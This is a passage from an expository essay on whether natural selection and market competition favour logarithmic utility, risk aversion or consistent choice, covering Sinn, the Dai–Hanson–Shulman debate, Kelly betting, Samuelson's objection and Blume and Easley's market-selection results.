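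Sinn proved that maximising the expected logarithm of the number of offspring is dominant in this sense. Logarithms turn the product of growth factors into a sum. If one type adds more to its sum per generation than another, on average, the expected gap grows in proportion to the number of generations T, while the gap's standard deviation grows only with √T. Chebyshev's inequality limits how likely a quantity is to stray far from its average, and here it forces the chance that the slower type keeps up towards zero. In Dai's example, C gains 0.5 on R per period on the base-10 scale, with a variance of 2.25. The chance that R is level or ahead after T periods is therefore at most 2.25T/(0.5T)², or 9/T. After 3,000 periods that is 0.3 per cent, which is a very loose bound but shrinks to zero as the proof requires. (As printed, the proof limits the variance of the difference between the growth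 factors, when it needs the difference between their logarithms. This is easy to repair.)

The proof assumes that luck is perfectly shared within a generation and independent between generations, and that no type ever dies out. Sinn treats extinction separately and gives survival absolute priority over growth, because a population that repeatedly accepts even a small fixed chance of extinction will almost certainly disappear, however much it grows in the meantime. Shulman's reply to Hanson targeted this argument. The logarithmic result doesn't depend on extinction, since Dai's R-choosers always leave at least one offspring each and still lose.

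Sinn also concludes that evolution may have reproduced expected utility theory along with its axioms, and that Allais's paradoxes matter only in the laboratory. The paper's own results don't support this. Giving survival absolute priority violates the continuity axiom. And Sinn expects creatures to be fairly risk-neutral about independent risks, so they would treat the same odds of the same number of offspring differently depending on whether the risk is independent or shared. Even when the risk is fully shared, the logarithm of an individual's own offspring isn't always the best guide. If each member of Dai's species could randomise independently, choosing R 45 per cent of the time, the type would typically multiply by 167 per period instead of 100.

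### Which final goals lead to a logarithm

Hanson's formula does resemble a true result from portfolio theory. Turnpike theorems concern an investor who cares only about wealth at some distant date and can change investments each period. With a long enough horizon, many details of the investor's utility function stop affecting the early choices, but its behaviour at very large amounts of wealth still matters.

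The relevant property is relative risk aversion, −x·U″(x)/U′(x), which is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when wealth rises by 1 per cent. It is 0 for linear utility, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/x, like the parameter ρ in Heller and Nehama's model. *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* (Huberman and Ross, 1983) showed that the best policy converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if relative risk aversion converges as wealth increases, with important qualifications to the "if". *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) states the theorem for utility that approaches a power function at high wealth, in which case the best strategy converges to the one for constant relative risk aversion. The logarithm is the special case in which that constant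 is 1.

If U is a power function, U(x) = xᵃ, and the periods are independent, the expected value of (r₁ × … × r_N)ᵃ is the product of the expected values of each rᵃ. So the creature does best by maximising the expected value of rᵃ in every period, however many periods there are. The table applies this to Dai's options, with K standing for some large population.

| Utility of final size x | Relative risk aversion at very large x | Early choices follow | Choice |
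|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | r | R |
| x + 1,000,000 log x | 0 | r | R |
| √x | ½ | √r | R |
| log x | 1 | log r | C |
| x/(x + K) | 2 | −1/r | C |

The second function is nearly logarithmic for populations of a few thousand and nearly linear for enormous ones. Over 3,000 periods only enormous populations matter, so the creature gambles from the start. The last function is close to linear while x is much smaller than K and then levels off. A creature with this utility is more cautious than a logarithmic one if it has time to grow well past K.

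Hanson's intuition works for agents that ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, because the logarithm of final size usually ends up close to its expected value when N is large. A linear creature doesn't ignore them. It values an outcome in proportion to its size, and in Dai's example the sizes grow faster than the probabilities shrink. (Paul Samuelson made a similar objection to investors who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth.)

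Yudkowsky instead concluded from the formula that if linear and logarithmic final goals both lead to logarithmic choices, creatures with a logarithmic *final* goal have no fitness advantage, because selection can act only on differences in behaviour. The premise is wrong for unbounded linear utility, since the linear creature picks R and the logarithmic one picks C. But the principle applies to other pairs in the table. Selection on this one choice cannot separate the logarithmic creature from one with utility x/(x + K), or from any with constant relative risk aversion above about 0.79, because they all pick C.

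The case for logarithmic utility also depends on the assumption that chance events multiply a population. Yudkowsky imagined options that instead square a population or reduce it to its square root. A million creatures become a trillion or a thousand, which on a base-10 logarithmic scale is a gain of 6 or a loss of 3, so a logarithmic creature would accept even odds. But one squaring and one square root cancel out, so a creature that met many such options should treat them as equal and opposite. Yudkowsky also described a trade in which a lineage gives up a tenth of its resources now in return for a promise to use the same amount to recreate copies of it in a billion years. Creatures that simply want many copies might use such contracts to become the most numerous. Hanson agreed that such worlds might be worth analysing, but said that nobody had yet done so and that the world so far had been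 "pretty multiplicative".

### A ceiling on resources

Dai's populations are impossibly large, so Shulman's point about finite resources applies again. If the accessible universe can support 10¹⁰⁰ creatures, a single C-chooser's lineage would fill it in 50 periods. An R-choosing lineage would need 34 good periods to fill it, and the chance of getting that many in the first 50 is about 0.8 per cent.

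With this limit, the expected population of the R-choosers after 50 periods is less than 1 per cent of the ceiling, compared with 100 per cent for the C-choosers. The rare histories that gave R its huge average now add little to it, because the population can't grow past the ceiling. The two meanings of "selected for" now agree, and a creature that wanted the largest expected share of the universe would prefer always choosing C to always choosing R. Shulman's premise about final goals is therefore compatible with cautious growth along the way. This result depends on having enough time to approach the ceiling. With only ten periods left, neither policy would come near it, and the linear creature would go back to choosing R.

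A ceiling also stops growth before the convergence in Sinn's proof is complete. In the earlier choice between 2 offspring for certain and a shared gamble on 1 or 3.6, a safe lineage with one founder would reach 10¹⁰⁰ members after 333 generations. A gambling lineage would have about an 8 per cent chance of getting there by then, so the safe lineage would be first with a probability of about 92 per cent, rather than the near certainty in the proof.

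If creatures don't know the maximum population, linear and logarithmic utility again lead to different choices. Dai imagined a universe that can hold 10¹⁰⁰ creatures with probability 0.9999 and 10²⁰⁰ with probability 0.0001. Linear and logarithmic creatures fight a war, and each side must pick a strategy that wins in only one of the two cases. The linear side bets on the larger universe, because one ten-thousandth of 10²⁰⁰ is still 10¹⁹⁶. The logarithmic side bets on the smaller one and almost always wins. Dai observed that both sides get what they want, since the linear side has the higher expected population and the logarithmic side has the higher expected logarithm of population. Shulman had made the related point that if creatures thought resources might grow without limit, that possibility would dominate their calculations, and they would avoid any struggle that endangered their access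 to those resources.

A war over fixed resources might be the last large gamble a lineage faces once it has nowhere left to grow. Hanson argued that selection could not have shaped an attitude to such an event, because no series of earlier last events has weeded out the creatures that handled them badly. Shulman replied that intelligent creatures with a direct preference for total success would work out the best behaviour for each new situation, without waiting for mutation and selection. Hanson answered that Shulman had assumed a particular attitude to risk in the phrase "total success". If selection favours logarithmic preferences over every timescale on which it acts, the true final preference might be logarithmic too.

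Neither of them can get the answer from past selection. The creatures that choose C while there is room to grow include some with logarithmic final utility and some that want the largest expected share of a finite universe. Both kinds would behave the same way until the last gamble, when only the second would give up a sure 1 per cent of the universe for a 2 per cent chance of all of it. Hanson was therefore right that evolution does not obviously produce risk neutrality about final outcomes, but the same reasoning means that past selection does not show that it produces logarithmic utility either.

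### Do growing lineages share their risks?

Dai also objected to the assumption that all members of a lineage share the same luck. As a lineage grows, its members settle in different places and live in different ways, so one drought no longer hits them all. Dai proposed a model in which a population splits in two whenever it reaches a certain size, and each half then has its own luck. After enough splits, the groups are like individuals with independent risks, and selection favours risk neutrality again. Dai could think of no hazards that spreading would not reduce except events like a nearby supernova or a huge asteroid strike, which would kill the cautious along with everyone else.

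In Dai's own example, the R-choosers need very little spreading to outgrow the C-choosers. If they divide evenly between two regions each period, and each region has its own coin, their typical growth factor rises from about 32 to about 126, compared with the C-choosers' 100.

Hanson replied that any risk can be split into a shared part and an independent part. Everyone agrees that creatures should be nearly risk-neutral about the independent part, so it makes sense to study the rest in a model where luck is fully shared. This is a fair defence of the model, but it doesn't establish how large the shared part is. The asteroid is also too extreme a test, because caution could make a difference in a disaster that hits most of a species but leaves survivors, as the ancient fall in human numbers that Robson and Robalino cite would have done.

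Dai then asked what selection would produce if both kinds of risk occurred. Suppose R-choosers all share the same luck in odd-numbered periods and have independent luck in even-numbered ones. The best of three simple policies is to choose C in odd periods and R in even ones, which multiplies the lineage by about 50,000 every two periods. Always choosing R typically multiplies it by about 16,000, and always choosing C by 10,000. We could describe the winner as maximising expected utility over its own offspring only if we used a logarithmic utility function in odd periods and a linear one in even periods. In real life, the switch between the two functions would depend on the creature's estimate of how far others share its luck.

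Dai thought this stretched the idea of a utility function too far. An investor has one utility function over income and derives from it a different attitude to each investment. Dai concluded that evolution selects behavioural strategies, and that this may explain why people have no direct preference about how many descendants they have. Hanson again replied that preferences can treat the two parts of a risk differently. This is possible, but a single utility function would then have to count other creatures' offspring too, as Grafen's does. Hanson later treated the matter as secondary, and *On Evolved Values* lists attitudes to correlated risks among the "details" of a future in which descendants value having more descendants.

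### The chance of having descendants forever

Both meanings of "selected for" concern the size of a population. In *Evolution of Risk Aversion*, Levy considers a different measure, the probability that an individual's line never dies out, and credits the idea to a 1977 dissertation by J. R. Meginniss.

In Levy's example, gamble A gives 2 offspring with probability 0.7 and none otherwise, while gamble B gives 9 with probability 0.2 and none otherwise. Each individual's luck is independent. B has the higher average, 1.8 against 1.4. Let x be the probability that a line of A-choosers dies out. This happens if the founder has no offspring, or if it has two and both of their lines die out, so x = 0.3 + 0.7x². The solution below 1 is about 0.43, so the line has a 57 per cent chance of surviving forever. For a line of B-choosers, the equation is x = 0.8 + 0.2x⁹, and the chance of surviving forever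 is only 16 per cent.

This measure favours caution even when risks are independent. With n offspring, the chance that at least one line survives is 1 − xⁿ, where x is the chance that a single child's line dies out. For x = 0.43, one child gives 57 per cent, two give 82 per cent and three give 92 per cent, so each extra child adds less. Levy proves that an individual maximising this chance is always risk-averse. In simulations with 1,000 random gambles, power functions with small exponents, such as offspring to the power 0.05 or 0.3, ranked the gambles in almost the same order as the survival chance did. The function with exponent 0.05 is close to a logarithm.

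Levy presents the measure as a complement to growth rates, and it doesn't predict which type will be common. If 100 founders choose A and 100 choose B, the chance that all the B lines die out is about one in 26 million. After 20 generations the B-choosers should outnumber the A-choosers by about 150 to one, although they descend from far fewer founders. Levy argues that type A keeps more genetic diversity, with about 57 surviving lines against 16, and so has a better chance of including someone who can survive a drastic environmental change. The measure is also useful for new mutations, which start with a single carrier. A mutation for choosing B would be lost 84 per cent of the time, however fast it would have spread if it had survived.

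Levy extends the idea to loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A parent offered a single gamble between gaining and losing one child should accept only if the chance of gaining exceeds 1/(1 + x), as would someone who weighs losses 1/x times as heavily as gains. In experiments, this weight is about 2.2, which implies a 55 per cent chance of having descendants forever. Levy notes that an older study estimated this chance at 54 per cent on average for Mexico and Israel. The match is weak evidence, because the same study's estimate for the United States was 20 per cent, which would imply a weight of only 1.25, and nobody knows the figure for the ancestors in whom the trait would have evolved.

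### Winner-take-all contests

In some contests the best performer takes nearly everything, as when a few male elephant seals father most of the pups. Second place is then worth no more than last, which can reward risk-taking. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, found that whether selection favours risk-takers in such contests depends on the size of the groups and on who competes with whom.

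In their main model, a very large population divides at random into groups of m. Each member draws a score from its type's gamble. The member with the highest score has m offspring of its own type, and the others have none. Three gambles, all with an average score of 1, show what happens in pairs:

- *Steady*: a score of 1 for certain.
- *Usually high*: 1.5 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0.
- *Long shot*: 2.5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0.25.

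Usually high beats Steady two times in three, so here selection favours the riskier gamble. But Steady beats Long shot two times in three, and Long shot beats Usually high five times in nine, so the three gambles form a cycle. If all three types are present, they can coexist with shares of 3/7 for Usually high, 3/7 for Long shot and 1/7 for Steady. Preferring the winner of each pair would violate transitivity, even though all the risks are independent and each type's success depends only on its expected number of offspring. That expected number changes with the opponents, so no fixed utility function over scores can represent it.

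The intuition about risk-taking is correct in large groups. One Long shot player in a group with nine Steady players wins a third of the time, compared with a tenth if all had an equal chance. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that in large enough groups selection favours the gamble with the best chance of the very highest scores. For a finite set of gambles, this is like having a utility function in which each score is worth far more than the one below it. This is consistent with risk neutrality about offspring, because the gambles are over scores, and a small difference in score can decide who wins and so make a large difference in offspring.

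The result weakens when the whole population competes in one contest and the winner produces the entire next generation. Suppose one type scores 1 or 2 with equal chance, and another scores 0 or 2 with equal chance. The first gamble is better, but both types are equally likely to score 2, and in a large population the winner is almost always drawn from the many players who do. If mutations are rare, the population switches between the two types and spends about half its time as each. But when the population is large and mutations are rare, a type takes over if its highest possible score exceeds its rival's.

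Dekel and Scotchmer suggest that contests in groups might explain why many studies find that men take more risks than women, but they call their evidence indirect at best. That evidence supports the explanation only if risk-taking is inherited, if it is the same trait in other species as in humans, and if human ancestors competed in such contests.

Shulman's war for the solar system would be closer to the single contest than to the many small ones, and it might happen only once. A lineage can also choose between a sure 1 per cent and a gamble on everything only while the other 99 lineages keep to the division. If they attack, a cautious lineage has no safe option left and may have to fight for the same reasons as a bold one.

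## Selection by wealth in betting and markets

Money can take the place of offspring in these arguments. An investor whose bets go well has more to bet next time, so wealth grows multiplicatively, as populations do, and investors who choose in one way can come to hold nearly all of it without anyone reproducing. Hedging is also easier with money, because a single investor can split a fortune between two assets, while a rabbit has to be white or dark and only a population can be a mix of both.

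### The Kelly rule

Suppose a gambler can bet any share of their money each round, at even odds, on a coin that lands in their favour 60 per cent of the time. If they stake a share f, a win multiplies their money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. The expected factor per round, 1 + 0.2f, is highest when they stake everything, but the long-run growth rate, (1 + f)⁰·⁶ × (1 − f)⁰·⁴, is highest when they stake 20 per cent.

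| Share staked | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round | $1 after 100 rounds, 60 of them won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $4.50 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $7.49 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $0.78 |
| 100% | 20% | Total loss | $0 |

Someone who stakes everything in each of ten rounds turns $1 into $6.19 on average. But they have only a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing with any money, in which case they have $1,024.

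John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that gamblers should maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains that, for an even-odds bet won with probability p, this means staking a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* recounts Kelly's analysis of horse races. A gambler who maximises expected wealth puts everything on one horse and is ruined when it loses, while Kelly's gambler divides the money among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning. Brennan and Lo derived the same pattern, called probability matching, for animals.

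Selection favours risk neutrality among animals facing independent risks, because each of a lucky animal's offspring takes its own gamble and the results average out. Money doesn't average out this way, because a winner's doubled fortune still depends on a single coin. If a million gamblers each start with a dollar and stake everything every round on separate coins that win 60 per cent of the time, about 37 still have money after 20 rounds. Together they have about $38 million, compared with $2.2 million for a million gamblers who follow the Kelly rule. After 40 rounds, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that every all-or-nothing gambler is broke.

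The economist Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued in 1991 that "noise traders", who trade on worthless information, could survive as a group because a few of them would get lucky. Blume and Easley reply in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that this argument lets the number of traders go to infinity before time does. With any fixed number of traders, the noise traders' share of the wealth eventually goes to zero. The reply is correct about the long run, but a large group can do very well in the meantime, as in the example of the million gamblers.

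### Samuelson's objection

A high growth rate is not a reason to follow the Kelly rule for someone who doesn't have logarithmic utility. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, Paul Samuelson (2011) accepted that a Kelly gambler is "virtually certain" to end up richer if the sequence is long enough. But if utility is a power of wealth, the rule is not optimal, however many rounds are played. In the example above, a gambler with utility √x should stake about 38 per cent in every round, and one with utility −1/x about 10 per cent. If utility has a ceiling and is finite at zero wealth, Samuelson found that the best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly's at low wealth and less at high wealth.

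Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the Kelly rule but concedes these points. The paper describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 favourable bets, each returning $1.14 on average per dollar staked. Kelly betting turned $1,000 into more than $100,000 in 166 runs, but left only $18 in the worst run. Staking half as much reached $100,000 only once, but left $145 in the worst run. Some people would reasonably prefer the smaller stakes.

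This objection doesn't refute the selection claim, which is about who ends up with the money, not whether anyone should want to. If the three gamblers bet on the same coin for 1,000 rounds and win 600, the Kelly gambler ends up with about 147 times as much as the one with utility −1/x and about 194 million times as much as the one with utility √x. Ziemba cites a stronger result by the economist Harry Markowitz. With probability 1, the Kelly investor eventually gets ahead of a rival who keeps to a mix of assets with a lower expected logarithm, and then stays ahead forever. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, conceded that such an investor will almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

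All three gamblers know the odds and maximise expected utility, so the winner succeeds because of a particular attitude to risk. A gambler who staked 20 per cent out of habit would do just as well.

### When prices depend on who has the money

In the 1950s several economists, most famously Milton Friedman, argued that competition removes firms that fail to maximise profits, even if no manager calculates the maximum. Blume and Easley call the corresponding idea about investors the market selection hypothesis. Market selection is harder to analyse than gambling at fixed odds because prices depend on investors' beliefs and wealth.

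Economists often study selection by wealth using Arrow securities, each of which pays one dollar only if a particular state of the world occurs. Markets are complete if traders can buy such a security for every state, or build the equivalent from other assets. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and A has a 60 per cent chance in every period. Two traders with logarithmic utility start with equal wealth and save the same share of it. Whatever the prices, logarithmic traders divide their savings between the securities in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the states. Alice knows the odds and puts 60 per cent of her savings into the security for A, while Bob thinks the states are equally likely and puts in 50 per cent of his.

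If the two securities together cost a dollar, the price of A is the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. It starts at 55 cents. Alice's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 when A occurs and by 0.4/0.5 when B occurs. After 100 periods, 60 of them A, Alice has 7.49 times as much as Bob and the price is 58.8 cents. This matches the 7.49 in the table because, at even odds, Bob's portfolio is equivalent to holding cash and Alice's to a Kelly bet. Blume and Easley note that Bayes' rule would change the relative probability of two hypotheses by the same factors. Although neither trader learns anything, the price therefore moves as a Bayesian learner's forecast would.

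In 1992 Blume and Easley proved a more general result. If investors all save at the same rate, one with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs eventually holds all the wealth. Other expected-utility maximisers can lose everything, even if their beliefs are correct. Suppose a risk-neutral investor who knows the odds starts with a thousandth of the wealth. Everyone else always splits their savings evenly between two securities, A and B, and may have no beliefs about the odds. A costs about 50 cents and pays 60 cents on average, so the risk-neutral investor puts everything into it. A would have to pay off eight times in a row before the investor was rich enough to raise its price to 60 cents, so the investor has a 98 per cent chance of losing everything to the others first.

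LeBaron (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated market. Wealth moved towards the investors with the best forecasting rules when all the investors had logarithmic utility, but with other utility functions it moved towards investors whose rules were far from the best. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise expected returns to their owners pay out so much in dividends that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them.

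### Patience and accurate beliefs

The results change when traders choose how much to save. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) showed that, in this case, those who predict accurately prosper among equally patient traders. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to any complete market in which total resources stay within fixed limits, and showed that survival there depends only on patience and beliefs.

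For the simple case in which the probabilities are the same in every period, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = log β − Σ p(s) log[p(s)/q(s)].

β is the trader's discount factor, the weight they give to utility next period relative to utility now. The sum is over the possible states s, where p(s) is the true probability of s and q(s) is the probability the trader assigns to it. This sum, called the relative entropy, is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. For Bob it is 0.0201, which is the rate at which the logarithm of Alice's relative wealth grew.

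A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption goes to zero. Patience can therefore make up for error. If Alice's discount factor is 0.95 and Bob's is 0.98, her index is log 0.95, or −0.051, and his is log 0.98 − 0.0201, or −0.040, so Alice vanishes and Bob ends up with everything. If total resources are constant, the price of A then approaches 50 cents and stays wrong.

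Why does risk aversion drop out of the formula? In complete markets, traders keep exchanging claims until no further trade could benefit both sides. For any history of states up to date t, this requires

u₁′(c₁)/u₂′(c₂) = k × (β₂/β₁)ᵗ × q₂/q₁,

where u′(c) is the value to each trader of a little more consumption, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities they gave to that history, and k is a constant. If trader 2 has the higher index, the right-hand side grows without limit. Trader 2 can't consume more than the total available, so u₂′ can't fall to zero. It follows that u₁′ must grow without limit, which happens only if trader 1's consumption goes to zero. The shape of trader 1's utility function affects how fast this happens but not whether it does.

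The proof assumes that every trader is strictly risk-averse and would give up almost anything to avoid consuming nothing, so it does not cover the risk-neutral investor in the earlier example. Among the traders it covers, selection no longer favours logarithmic utility over other degrees of risk aversion.

Selection against small errors is also slow. The belief that A has a 58 per cent chance has a relative entropy of only 0.0008. If someone with this belief and Alice both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, Alice typically takes about 5,600 periods to become 100 times richer than them.

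The same calculation applies to traders who learn. Blume and Easley consider Bayesians who all eventually learn the true probabilities but have different numbers of unknown quantities to estimate. Those with more to estimate learn more slowly and vanish. With one extra unknown, the relative wealth of a trader with logarithmic utility falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare Bayesians with "no-regret" learners, whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Even if no-regret learners' total shortfall grows only as the logarithm of time, their share of wealth can still shrink towards zero when they compete with a Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth. A Bayesian who initially gives the truth a probability of 1 per cent and bets on their own forecasts always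 has at least a hundredth of the wealth they would have had if they had known the truth from the start. But if the list omits the truth, the Bayesian's shortfall can grow in every period. Easley and colleagues therefore describe Bayesian learning as highly fragile and no-regret learning as more robust.

### Incomplete markets and growing economies

Accurate beliefs help a trader only if the trader can bet on them. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that always returns 2 for every 1 invested. A realist knows this, while an optimist is sure that the return is 3. They are equally patient, and both have utility proportional to √c for consumption c. People with this utility function save more when they expect a higher return, so the realist saves a quarter of their wealth in each period and the optimist three eighths. Their savings earn the same actual return, so the ratio of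 the optimist's wealth to the realist's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the realist has about 2.5 per cent of the total after nine periods.

The realist fully understands the asset and saves the right amount given their own preferences. In a complete market, the realist could sell the optimist a security that paid only if the return was 3, and the optimist would pay for a worthless claim. Without such a security, the optimist's mistake only leads them to save more.

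Logarithmic utility is more robust here. A trader with logarithmic utility and no other income saves the same share of their wealth whatever return they expect, so optimism would not make them save more. According to Blume and Easley, Sandroni noted that traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs do well even in incomplete markets. *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes a related result that when Kelly investors already hold nearly all the wealth and so set the prices, the wealth of investors following any other rule grows more slowly, whether or not markets are complete.

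Economic growth also changes which traders survive. If total resources grow at a rate g and each trader has constant relative risk aversion ρ, Blume and Easley's calculation adds (1 − ρ)g to the survival index. Suppose g is 2 per cent, Alice has a ρ of 3, Bob has a ρ of 1.5, and they are equally patient. The extra term lowers Alice's index by 0.04 and Bob's by 0.01. Bob's error lowers his index by another 0.02, for a total of 0.03, so his index is still higher than Alice's and she vanishes.

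Blume and Easley warn against reading this as selection for boldness, because the same term would appear in an economy without risk. In standard models of this kind, ρ also measures how much a person dislikes uneven consumption over time. Someone with a high ρ who expects to be richer later wants to consume more now, so saves less.

### Borovička's recursive preferences

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studies agents with Epstein–Zin preferences, which have separate parameters for risk aversion and for the willingness to move consumption between periods (the intertemporal elasticity of substitution). In the standard model, each is the reciprocal of the other. An Epstein–Zin agent can use expected utility to rank gambles that are settled in one period, but it may violate the theory when it ranks gambles over whole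 streams of consumption. For instance, it may prefer to learn early how its life will turn out even if the news would change none of its decisions.

Borovička considers two types of agent with such preferences and different beliefs. When risk aversion exceeds the reciprocal of the elasticity, the agents with less accurate beliefs take over, or both types survive, across broad ranges of plausible values. Borovička traces this to how the agents share risk, speculate and save. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and so earns more of the extra return for bearing risk. An agent that expects high returns from its bets may also save more, if it is willing enough to postpone consumption. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on the paper, identifies separating risk aversion from the elasticity as the key to the result.

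So even in complete markets, selection for accurate beliefs depends on the form of the agents' preferences. But both types in the model have recursive preferences, so the result doesn't show expected-utility maximisers losing to other kinds of agents.

### Do markets select for expected utility?

In Sandroni's model and in Blume and Easley's 2006 paper, every trader maximises expected utility by assumption, so the models can show which maximisers survive but not whether maximisers as a group outlast other traders. Blume and Easley also show that Savage's axioms do not restrict a trader's successive forecasts. A trader who becomes more confident of A every time B occurs can satisfy all the axioms and still vanish from the market.

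A 2008 study by Scott Condie, which Blume and Easley summarise, comes closer to a direct test. Some of its traders are averse to ambiguity: they consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each portfolio by its lowest expected utility across that set. They compete in a complete market with expected-utility maximisers who have correct beliefs. The ambiguity-averse traders vanish if the economy as a whole faces risk and their set includes the true probabilities. If the economy as a whole faces no risk, they can survive by holding riskless portfolios, but they do not affect prices in the long run.

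This is evidence that markets can select against a departure from expected utility. But nobody in Condie's model exploits the ambiguity-averse traders' inconsistencies. These traders either avoid risk and miss the return for bearing it, or take risks and behave like expected-utility maximisers with pessimistic beliefs, who would vanish too.

*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) compares more and less rational traders using replicator dynamics, in which a type's share grows faster the more its payoff exceeds the average. Whether the less rational traders persist depends on how the two types affect each other's payoffs and how much the frictions they face differ. In 2008, Blume and Easley criticised earlier models of this kind for using replicator dynamics largely out of habit, although it describes imitation among traders only under special assumptions.

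Wealth selection affects terminal values mainly through saving. If two traders are equally patient and have the same beliefs and attitude to risk, their wealth will grow at the same rate whether they spend money on feasts or on temples. A trader who spends less will grow richer than the other, and in the 1992 model an investor who bet correctly and spent nothing would eventually own everything. Such a market therefore favours agents that want wealth for its own sake, or that want something they can put off buying indefinitely.

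## Why natural selection leaves inconsistent choices in place

In most of the market models, traders choose consistently by assumption. William Cooper and the mathematician Warren D. Smith have each argued that natural selection makes organisms do so. Cooper derives Savage's axioms from reproductive success, while Smith argues that inconsistent organisms lose their resources to others and die out.

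### Cooper's derivation

Cooper, who helped to name adaptive coin-flipping, published an evolutionary derivation of Savage's axioms in 1987 and later based a book on it. *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (Cooper, 2009) presents a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies conform to these axioms. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly the whole population follows it.

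The key assumption is that selection favours the choices with the highest expected number of offspring. Much of the consistency then follows from arithmetic. Each way of storing nuts gives a squirrel some average number of offspring, and ranking the options by these averages can't produce a cycle. The axiom that resembles independence also follows. Suppose short winters have a probability of 0.7. One way of storing nuts leaves 3 offspring after a short winter and another leaves 2, but both leave 1 after a long winter. The averages are 2.4 and 1.7. If long winters left no offspring either way, both averages would fall by 0.3 and their order would stay the same. Allais's subjects often reversed their choice after a change of this kind.

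Cooper's *Appendix* (2009) gives the full proof, which assumes a set of conditions called Model 1, and extends the same foundations to subjective probability and deductive logic. In *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, Miller (2009) calls the overall thesis bold because Cooper wants evolution to explain the standards of good reasoning as well as our ability to reason.

Expected offspring is the right measure only when risks are independent, since shared risk can favour types that violate Savage's axioms. Even when risks are independent, the theorem is limited because the axioms cover every conceivable act, including acts that no squirrel has ever had the chance to choose. Selection can, at most, make organisms consistent across the choices they actually face. If two types of squirrel differ only in what they would do in a kind of winter that never comes, they leave the same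 number of offspring, so selection can't replace one with the other.

### Smith's exploitable organisms

*Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith, 2008) starts from Omohundro's proof that an agent without a consistent utility function will accept trades that drain its resources. Such organisms would presumably lose out to their competitors, so Smith expects four billion years of evolution to have made humans utility maximisers "to a good approximation". Smith acknowledges that experiments by Allais and others are evidence against this, and suggests that humans may not have evolved enough yet.

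Smith gives three examples of exploitation. An anglerfish waves a lure and eats the fish that come to bite it. Many orchids have flowers that look and smell like female wasps or moths, and males pollinate the flowers while trying to mate with them. One species of vampire bat walks towards a hen like a chick. When the hen offers the warm patch of skin she uses for brooding, the bat bites it and drinks her blood.

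These victims could all be exploited even if their preferences were consistent. The fish prefers food to no food and mistakes the lure for food. A perfect expected-utility maximiser with the same eyesight would also swim into the predator's mouth. Smith describes the examples as exploitation of "imperfect utility functions", or of animals that imperfectly pursue their own fitness, but an agent can pursue the wrong thing, or be wrong about the world, without violating any axiom.

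The examples also suggest that exploitation can go on indefinitely. An anglerfish can live by its lure only as long as plenty of fish fall for it. A male wasp that hesitated at everything resembling a female would waste less time on orchids, but it would lose real mates to less cautious rivals.

Smith also applies the argument to societies. Majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Smith concludes that the usual voting systems therefore leave a society open to exploitation, and that societies that use them should die out. Many countries have used such systems for a long time without disappearing.

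None of these cases has a bookmaker. In the proof, the inconsistent agent's losses have no limit because someone keeps offering it the same trades. A bee with cyclic preferences among three flowers drinks the nectar of whichever one it picks, and nobody can then sell it a swap. It loses only the difference between that nectar and the best available, which is tiny if the flowers are about equally good.

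### Omohundro's bird

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) says that evolution pushes animals to be rational "but only in the situations that actually occur", so some inconsistencies can remain. He describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If birds had evolved among such bumpers, he says, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. A system that can examine and rewrite itself, by contrast, could look for its weaknesses in advance.

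Selection against these attacks can be weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one male in 10,000 meets a shiny bumper and loses all its offspring as a result. A mutation that prevented the attacks would raise a male's expected offspring by only 0.01 per cent. In a population of 1,000 birds, luck in who breeds would affect the mutation's spread more than an advantage that small. If the mutation also made males slower to chase away real rivals, and this reduced their offspring by 1 per cent, selection would remove it.

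The bird's problem, like the fish's, may be a false belief, but the point about rare situations applies equally to cyclic preferences that no ancestor had to act on.

Omohundro adds that human irrationality always shows up in situations that seldom arose during our evolution. But in models built by biologists at the University of Bristol, the fittest animal seems to choose inconsistently even in the environment it evolved in.

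### A forager whose choices form a cycle

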